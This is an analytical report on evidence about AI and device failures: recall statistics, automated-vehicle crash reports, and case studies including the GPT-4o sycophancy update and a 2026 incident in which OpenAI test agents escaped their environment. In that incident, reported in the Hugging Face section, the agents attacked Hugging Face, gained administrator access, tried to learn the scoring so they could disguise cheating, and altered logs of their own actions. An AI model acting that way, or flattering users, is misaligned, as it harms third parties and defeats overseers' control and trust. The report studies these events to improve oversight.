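Devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled as devices with one. The comparison does not adjust for other differences between the devices, such as whether they include hardware, so it does not show that testing on patients prevents recalls. An ultrasound machine with an AI feature can be recalled for reasons unrelated to the AI, such as overheating or a faulty cable.

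Ren and colleagues therefore adjusted for more than 30 characteristics at once. They report hazard ratios, which compare how quickly two groups of devices get recalled when their other recorded characteristics are the same. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Characteristic | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Software combined with hardware | 4.45 | 1.92–10.66 |
| Safety notices in Europe but no reports in MAUDE | 4.28 | 1.01–13.10 |
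| Reported problems with how people used the device | 3.33 | 0.97–10.71 |
| Information about clinical studies missing | 1.39 | 0.84–3.52 |

With only 43 recalls, the intervals are very wide. The interval for missing information includes 1, so the data are compatible with no effect. The paper still lists missing information among its main findings because it counted any factor with at least an 80% probability of raising the risk. The adjusted difference is also small for devices known to have no study. In the model, a typical radiology device with no reported problems has a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study, and 3.7% with one.

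The adjusted figures could also be too low. If poor testing leads to problems in use, and those problems lead to a recall, adjusting for the problems removes part of the effect of poor testing. The statistical method also pulls uncertain effects towards zero, which is sensible with so many variables but may hide a real effect.

Lee and colleagues found a larger effect. Of the 950 devices they studied, 60 had been recalled, and the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). They adjusted for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for hardware, which had the largest hazard ratio in the other study. Both teams took their devices from the FDA's list, so the two samples largely overlap.

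Even a perfect adjustment for the recorded characteristics would not prove that clinical studies prevent recalls. A company that pays for a study may also have better engineers, and another may have done a study without publishing it. The term "study" is also broad, and details of the design were available for only four of the 13 recalled devices with a clinical study, according to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. There are good reasons to test a device on patients before release, but the recall data add only modest support for doing so.

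Lee and colleagues found that 43% of recalls of AI medical devices came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. This share could be inflated because recently cleared devices can't yet have had a late recall. Their estimates of how long devices go without a recall allow for this and also show an early peak. About 3.4% of devices had a recall in the first year, and about 1.6% a year in the next two. Makers should therefore monitor devices most intensively just after release.

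AI devices have fewer recalls and adverse events than other 510(k) devices, according to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. They may well be safer, since most only analyse images. A wrong reading may also be harder to notice, and so to report, than a broken hip implant.

### Software updates

Makers update AI devices far more often than they recall them. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 analysis by Li, Guo and colleagues in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had changed software version since release. The other 55% may be stable, left unchanged by makers to avoid another review, or incompletely recorded.

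Updates make recall figures harder to interpret. If a maker fixes a dangerous fault in an ordinary update and doesn't call it a recall, the fix won't appear in recall statistics. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they left such updates out. The recall rate can therefore be low even if makers have fixed many dangerous faults. Sebin and Karaman Sebin add that records often don't link an adverse event to the software version in use. Without that link, nobody can check whether an update caused a problem or solved one.

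### A study that counted every use

Reports and recalls don't include how often people used a product, so they can't be used to calculate how often problems occur. Researchers in Kenya could calculate this because reviewers examined 1,469 consultations at sixteen primary-care clinics where a language model advised staff. According to Sebin and Karaman Sebin, the model made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 of these consultations (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 consultations (8.0%), the model fully removed an existing risk.

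A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how many treatments failed within 14 days, and no serious adverse events that investigators attributed to the AI. Even if all of them had been in the AI group, by the rule of three such events could still affect up to about one patient in 3,200. An incident database would have included some of the 115 harmful recommendations, if staff had noticed them, but none of the 118 helpful ones.

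### Crash reports on automated vehicles

The main public record of crashes involving driving automation omits miles driven, the obvious denominator for a crash rate. Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required named companies to report certain crashes. The rules cover automated driving systems, which are meant to drive without a human driver under set conditions, and driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a person watches the road.

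The reports work well as a warning system, and NHTSA calls them a primary source of information about potential defects. In May 2026 the agency opened an investigation of the self-driving company Avride after 16 crashes. By August, Avride had recalled the software in 223 vehicles, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*.

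*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that crash reports are a poor basis for comparing companies. NHTSA warns on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page that companies don't have to say how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. A maker whose cars transmit crash data automatically may also report more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to call.

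Companies can ask to keep confidential the three fields an outside investigator would most want: the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Hill and Parkinson (2026) encountered this problem with redacted federal records of deaths involving Tesla's systems in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

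Crash filings need careful cleaning before anyone can count the crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reduced 3,773 filings on automated driving systems to 2,668 separate incidents. Some entries also mean different things at different companies. For crashes from 2021 to 2024, the most obvious filter for driverless vehicles returns 455 Waymo crashes and one other, because Waymo's rival Cruise filled in that field differently.

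Operators send a tow truck whenever an automated vehicle can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage, so towing isn't a reliable sign of a serious crash in these records. A tow truck removed only the automated vehicle in 791 crashes, and the other party's vehicle in 159.

Since most companies publish no mileage, Jang compared the types of crash. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of all crashes for driverless vehicles than for human drivers, between about a fifth and just over half of the human share, depending on the definitions. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated vehicle hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times it was hit from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

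These figures suggest that automated vehicles rarely cause rear-end crashes. They don't show that these vehicles crash less often, because the share of one type of crash also falls if other types become more common.

Comparisons of injury figures also need to account for empty vehicles. In one comparison, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones, but about half of the driverless vehicles had nobody inside. Among driverless vehicles with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty vehicles explain about two fifths of the gap.

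Companies also write the descriptions of their own crashes. Jang used a language model to classify, from these descriptions, which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle, but the model's classification matched in only seven.

Researchers can calculate crash rates for Waymo because it publishes its mileage. Jang cites a 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues, who found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. This is much better evidence than a count of reports, but it doesn't cover companies that keep their mileage secret.

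Even with mileage data, crash rates depend on how researchers divide up the miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026, including minor ones, and estimates the miles driven in each city. The last column gives the crash rates calculated from these figures.

| City | Crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles |
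|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 |

Austin looks more than three times as dangerous as Phoenix, probably partly because of how the estimate allocates recent miles. It uses each city's share of all Waymo's past driving. Waymo has operated in Phoenix for much longer, so Phoenix probably gets too many recent miles and Austin too few. Some of the difference may be real, but the table can't show how much.

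### Infrastructure and AI incident databases

No comparable public record appears to exist for AI in electricity, gas or water networks. Utilities report major outages and leaks to their regulators, but a report that lists a failed valve as the cause may not include whether software sent the command to close it. The EU database will leave out critical-infrastructure systems, so outsiders may not learn how many are in use. The hypothetical gas firm would have to learn from its own logs and its customers.

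Public AI incident databases cover a wider range of products, but their editors depend mostly on journalists and court or government files. The Avride entry in The Machine Record, for example, combines news reports with the regulator's recall notice and includes the company's reply that its incidents had become less frequent relative to mileage. That is enough to understand what went wrong, but entries like this exist only because someone published the story, and a chatbot that insults a customer is more likely to make the news than a pump controller that slowly gets worse. A firm can therefore use these databases to list possible hazards, but not to estimate how common any of them is.

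Official statistics under the new AI laws have barely begun. Neither the EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems nor New York's law applies yet. California's law is in force, and from 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual anonymised summaries of the reports. Anonymity should make companies more willing to report, but it will prevent outsiders from comparing them.

### Why careful makers can look worse

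Babic and colleagues warn that the products with the most reports may simply have the most diligent makers. For example, two X-ray products might each miss 100 cancers a year. If one maker checks old scans and reports 80 of the misses, while the other waits for complaints and reports five, the first maker's product will look 16 times as dangerous in the database.

Recall counts are also hard to interpret. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices that Lee and colleagues studied but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. It is just as plausible that these companies sell more devices and employ more people to look for faults. Without sales figures, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

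Counting uses would solve only part of this problem, because the careful maker in the example would still report 16 times as many misses per scan. Regulators would also need to know how hard each maker looked for misses. To remove any advantage from not looking, they could require every maker to have independent experts check a random sample of the same size, say 2,000 uses a year, and publish the results whether or not anyone had complained.

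Individual reports would still be needed for rare and unexpected failures. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that each one include the software version, the setting, what the AI produced, how the user responded and, where possible, the number of uses. The gas firm could report every false closure this way, along with the total number of stations in service. Three false closures in a year would break its promise of at most one per hundred if it had 50 stations in service, but not if it had 400.

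## Case reports of failures

A case report can explain why the people who could have prevented a failure didn't, because investigators read emails, interview staff and put the events in order. This is rarely clear from counts of recalls and crashes. Courts and public authorities examined the three cases below from older industries. The other three cases come from AI developers, and for two of them nearly all the evidence comes from the company's own account.

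### The Boeing 737 MAX

US rules required Boeing to assess how badly each function's failure could affect the aircraft, and to design the function accordingly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. One new function, MCAS, automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down if the nose rose too far. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. That version needed signals from two kinds of sensor to act, and could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees.

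In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where it relied on a single sensor and could repeatedly move the tail by 2.5 degrees. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

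Boeing also cited the system's good record on a military tanker, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters. But the two versions differed in important ways, and Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences.

Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, in an analysis that a congressional committee released in December 2019. The agency reminded pilots of an emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, which was still unfinished when the second crash happened nineteen weeks after the first.

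The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months. MCAS now compares two sensors and acts only once per event. Congress required aircraft manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS, and gave the agency more control over the employees who certify designs on its behalf. Even after these reforms, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024 because workers had left out four bolts, and Boeing could find no record of the work.

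An AI provider can make the same mistake with a very small change. Suppose the gas firm's software may close one valve without confirmation, and an engineer raises that limit to four by editing one number in a settings file. A wrong command could now cut off four times as many homes. Reviewers who start from the list of hazards would notice this, but those who start from the amount of new code probably wouldn't. The FAA failed at a later step. Its analysts measured the danger after the first crash, but no rule connected their figure to a decision.

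### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants with a CE mark. Under EU device law at the time, a notified body had to examine the design file and audit the quality management system. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, which certified the system from 1997.

From about 2001, PIP filled most of its implants with a cheap gel made from industrial silicone, while its file described an approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, according to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, and announced every visit in advance. Staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived.

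Surgeons noticed that the implants ruptured unusually often, and French inspectors discovered the unapproved gel in March 2010. By then about 300,000 women had PIP implants. A 2012 British government review found that the implants ruptured about twice as often as other brands but found no evidence of a long-term health risk. A French court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison for fraud.

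TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it too. The Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to act if it saw evidence that a device might not comply. In 2021, a Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent. EU device law now requires notified bodies to carry out at least one unannounced audit every five years and to test samples of the product.

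A quality audit mostly compares a firm's records with its procedures, so a firm that falsifies its records can pass. The AI Act has the same weakness, because Annex VII requires periodic audits but doesn't require any to be unannounced. An assessor could reduce the risk by visiting a customer without telling the provider and comparing the digital fingerprint of the model in use there with that of the version in the technical documentation. Business records would also help. PIP's invoices would probably have shown that it bought far too little approved gel, and a developer's computing bills could reveal a training run missing from its technical documentation.

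### The Cruise collision

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The federal crash-reporting order required Cruise to report a serious crash within one day and send an update within ten days.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, as it would after a minor crash, and dragged her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

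Before Cruise met officials the day after the crash, more than 100 of its employees knew that its driverless car had dragged a pedestrian, according to a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate. In the meetings, managers mostly didn't mention the dragging. They played a video of the crash and expected officials to notice the dragging themselves, but connection problems interrupted the video in some meetings. Cruise's written reports to the federal regulator also left out the dragging.

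The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. It obtained the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then recalled the software in 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives. It paid $1.5 million to the federal regulator and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the taxis in December 2024.

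Pulling over is the safe response to most collisions, but in this one it caused much of the harm. The gas firm's stop function poses a similar problem, so the firm should test what its software does after something has gone wrong.

Cruise's omission is a harder problem because every field on a crash form can be accurate while the most important fact is missing. Authorities could require a description of everything the system did until it stopped, along with the raw data. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, a harsh finding from a firm that Cruise was paying. A better form wouldn't have changed that attitude, but it would have made it harder for Cruise's managers to withhold information.

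### The over-flattering ChatGPT update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, had to go through four kinds of check. The company ran automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour, and experts held conversations with it. Safety tests, which could block a launch, mainly covered harm by malicious users. Finally, a small group of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions.

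The automated results were good and users in the A/B test liked the new version, but some experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI overruled them and completed the release on 25 April. The model turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive decisions. None of the release tests had measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

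By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem from user feedback and its own monitoring. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a fault lasting less than a week could still reach a huge number of people.

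OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an early trial for volunteers.

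The A/B test could not have caught this fault, however many people took part, because it measured users' approval of the answers, which the model had just been trained to win. Firms therefore need at least one release test that doesn't depend on the training signal.

Given what OpenAI knew then, it is less clear that the company was wrong to overrule its testers. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, and in its account it doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that went well. A firm could measure how often its testers are right by recording each tester's verdict before launch and comparing it with what happened. It could also decide in advance how many objections would delay a release, rather than debating this on launch day.

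### Three faults in Anthropic's service

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company checks changes to its service with benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, then tries them on a small share of traffic. It also requires its Claude models to perform equally well on all three kinds of chip they run on.

On 5 August 2025, a fault began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long texts, which gave worse answers. The fault affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, got at least one of these worse answers.

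Two other faults began in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word. Engineers had unknowingly hidden the second fault with a workaround in December 2024. They exposed it when they removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the cause.

Users noticed the faults before Anthropic did and started complaining in early August. Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual complaints, and it didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its tests had missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic fixed or reversed most of the changes between 2 and 16 September. It also developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality tests continuously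 on the live service.

None of this involved a change to the models, so a provider that retests only after updating a model would have had no reason to test. Few people would think of a traffic adjustment as a change to an AI system.

Better records could make such faults much easier to find. Suppose 10% of normal answers and 20% of misrouted answers contain an error. The table uses the same formula and settings as the earlier example of lung-cancer software.

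| What the firm checks | Error rate | Answers needed to detect the fault |
|---|---|---|
| All answers, with 0.8% misrouted | 10.08% | About 870,000 |
| All answers, with 16% misrouted | 11.6% | About 2,300 |
| Only answers from the affected servers | 20% | About 70 |

A firm that logs which server produced each answer can compare servers. Without that field, it has to detect a very small change in the average across all servers.

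### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI tests its models' hacking abilities in an isolated environment. For these tests, it turns off the safeguards that stop its public models from attacking computer systems, so that it can measure the tested models' full ability. Safety during the tests therefore depends on the isolation and on staff who monitor them. In July 2026, agents in one such test left the environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran on two models, one of them an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

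The dates below come from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unapproved message board, and agents going online without permission |
| 27 June | After a security alert, staff on call find agents using the message board but let the test continue |
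| 8–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its data are affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That description favours OpenAI, since the alert came three days after Hugging Face had told the public. Testing was still under way at that point. Axios reports that on 19 July agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems.

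OpenAI apparently had no legal duty to report the attack under the laws written for frontier AI. A California official told an August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, Mission Local reports. That law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. The EU's reporting duty begins when a model goes on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out, and the model chiefly responsible for the attack was never put on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, also cites the EU AI Act's exemption for testing before release.

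This gap is serious because developers test their most capable models with the fewest safeguards before release. Arnold and Llerena argue that the incident shows a need for stronger information-sharing requirements. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to toughen its law, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. A rule covering any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, whether or not anyone got hurt, would have applied to this case.

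OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Three people worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One was Ryan Greenblatt, the critic of safety cases. Forlini reports that the investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

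The investigators corrected OpenAI's first explanation, which was that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions. They concluded that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could disguise their cheating. The agents had also worked on altering the records of their own actions, so a firm investigating such an incident needs logs that the system under test can't change.

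However, the investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July, a period that OpenAI had set, whereas an aircraft maker can't choose which days accident investigators examine. It therefore left out the most important management decision, which was the staff's decision on 27 June to let the test continue, and the slow response after the attack. Only OpenAI's own report covers those, and in it the company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

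METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and submit the worst to independent investigation or review, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR has also published a list of questions for investigators and of the access they might need. Brundage and colleagues propose that a serious incident automatically trigger a new audit. Such audits would be more useful if auditors could examine evidence from any date and interview whoever made the decisions.

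On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable, that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and that it put growth ahead of safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident.

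California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on the state's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, not on SB 53. The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up profits from the practices in question (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The allegations remain unproven, and OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company also said that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

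OpenAI also paused some work on its models and delayed the release of its next one, Astra. It says it now watches agents' reasoning and actions more closely and can stop a dangerous test faster. The June alert worked, but the people who received it decided to carry on, so more monitoring alone would not have been enough. OpenAI needed a rule that a test stops whenever an agent is found outside its permitted area, and restarts only if a named senior person agrees.

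### Who noticed, and how long it took

| Case | Who noticed first | From the start of the fault to the first effective action |
|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Crash investigators | 22 months after the aircraft entered service |
| PIP | Surgeons | About nine years |
| Cruise | Cruise's staff, but the DMV heard from another agency | 22 days |
| GPT-4o update | Users and OpenAI's monitoring | 3 days |
| Anthropic's routing fault | Users | 30 days |
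| Hugging Face | An OpenAI team saw early signs; Hugging Face detected the attack | Almost two months after the first signs |

Software companies can reverse a change within hours, whereas Boeing needed 20 months to return its aircraft to service. Most of the delay at the AI developers came before anyone decided to act. People outside the company provided much of the evidence in every case, so a complaints channel that engineers read may be as useful as another automated test. In a separate incident, The Next Web reports, outside researchers also discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, which none of the monitoring in place had detected.

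### Rushed work and compliance for show

Kroll and colleagues argue that disasters usually begin with dangers that someone in the organisation already knew about. They blame habits such as constant rushing, suppressing bad news, and "symbolic compliance", where a firm creates the documents and job titles that rules require without reducing any risk.

Chernobyl is an example of haste. Managers postponed a safety test until late at night so that the plant could keep supplying power to factories trying to meet end-of-quarter quotas. The night shift then ran the test without recognising that the reactor was in a dangerous state.

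Haste explains some of the six cases better than others. Boeing was racing to match a more efficient Airbus, and congressional investigators found that schedule and cost had influenced its safety decisions. But PIP wanted to save money on silicone, and neither Anthropic's account nor OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update lists a deadline as a cause. California alleges a culture of haste at OpenAI, which the company disputes.

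PIP is the clearest case of symbolic compliance, since its certified quality system mainly produced false records. Honest firms can drift towards symbolic compliance too. Kroll and colleagues say documentation is useful only if people use it when making decisions, and warn that a large volume of irrelevant documents can be worse than none. A firm could test itself by asking when its risk file last delayed a release or changed a design, and if nobody can remember, the file probably has little effect on decisions.

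Firms can also satisfy a standard by changing what it measures. A stress test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff showed that the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The bank then changed the assumptions in its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates rose. Boeing had a financial incentive to describe MCAS as a minor addition, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. Regulators who set a threshold should therefore ask who saves money by staying just below it.

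The usual remedy is a safety culture, meaning shared habits that make it normal for people to report dangers and for managers to act on the reports. Kroll and colleagues warn that a firm can't simply install one. Appointing an official critic, for example, often achieves little. Experiments have found that dissent has limited effects when colleagues regard it as a formality. The critic needs access to information, protection from retaliation, and influence over the decision. OpenAI's testers had access to information but couldn't stop the release.

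One practice from the technology industry strengthens such objections. Teams that run large websites agree with managers on an allowance for failure, called an "error budget" (unlike the regulator's allowance for wrong approvals discussed earlier). A service that must work 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If outages use up that time, the team delays new features. Executives can override the rule, but they must then explain why in a written review.

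This works because managers accept the limit before they know which launch it will delay. It is harder to apply to rare disasters, because a month that looks safe uses up none of the budget. The gas firm could instead base its budget on near misses, such as wrong commands that operators cancelled in time.

### Why famous accidents mislead

Case reports of failures can mislead readers about causes because they leave out the firms that didn't fail. Suppose that 80 of 100 firms rush their releases, that ten of the 100 have a serious failure, and that rushing has no effect on the risk of failure. About eight of the ten failures would still occur at firms that rush, so someone who studied only the failures might well conclude that rushing was a cause.

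In hindsight, the 27 June alert at OpenAI looks like an obvious warning, but the published accounts don't say how many similar alerts staff had investigated without finding anything serious. Kroll and colleagues partly address this problem by discussing organisations with good safety records as well as disasters. But researchers picked those organisations because they had succeeded, and unsuccessful firms may have had many of the same habits. The paper gives no accident rates for comparing the two groups.

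Famous accidents also make certified industries look less safe than they are. In 2024, the statisticians Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated the risk of death each time a passenger boards a commercial flight.

| Period | Passenger deaths |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 per 350,000 boardings |
| 2008–2017 | 1 per 7.9 million boardings |
| 2018–2022 | 1 per 13.7 million boardings |

The risk of flying fell almost fortyfold. It was lowest in the last period, even though that period includes both 737 MAX crashes, which exposed the most notorious certification failure in decades.

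The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. After the last of these, it introduced SUBSAFE, a programme that requires evidence for every part that keeps water out. It has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. But in 1968 it lost the USS Scorpion, which it had sent back to sea before completing the safety work. Kroll and colleagues attribute that loss to rushing, though investigators have never agreed on its cause.

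Neither record proves that certification caused the improvement in safety. Engines, weather radar, pilot training and submarine design also improved over those decades. Some of those improvements came from accident investigations and the rules that followed, so the effects are hard to separate. Still, these figures make it hard to dismiss certification as mostly paperwork.

A case report is strongest when it disproves a general claim. The PIP case shows that a certified quality system doesn't guarantee a truthful product file, and the GPT-4o update shows that a model can pass all its release tests and still need withdrawing. Judging how common such failures are requires knowing how many chances there were to fail, just as crash counts need mileage. California's complaint refers to more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI but doesn't give the number of test runs. Eighty in a thousand runs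 would be alarming, while 80 in ten million would suggest that the containment nearly always holds. Even then, the low rate wouldn't make the attack on Hugging Face, one of the 80, less serious.
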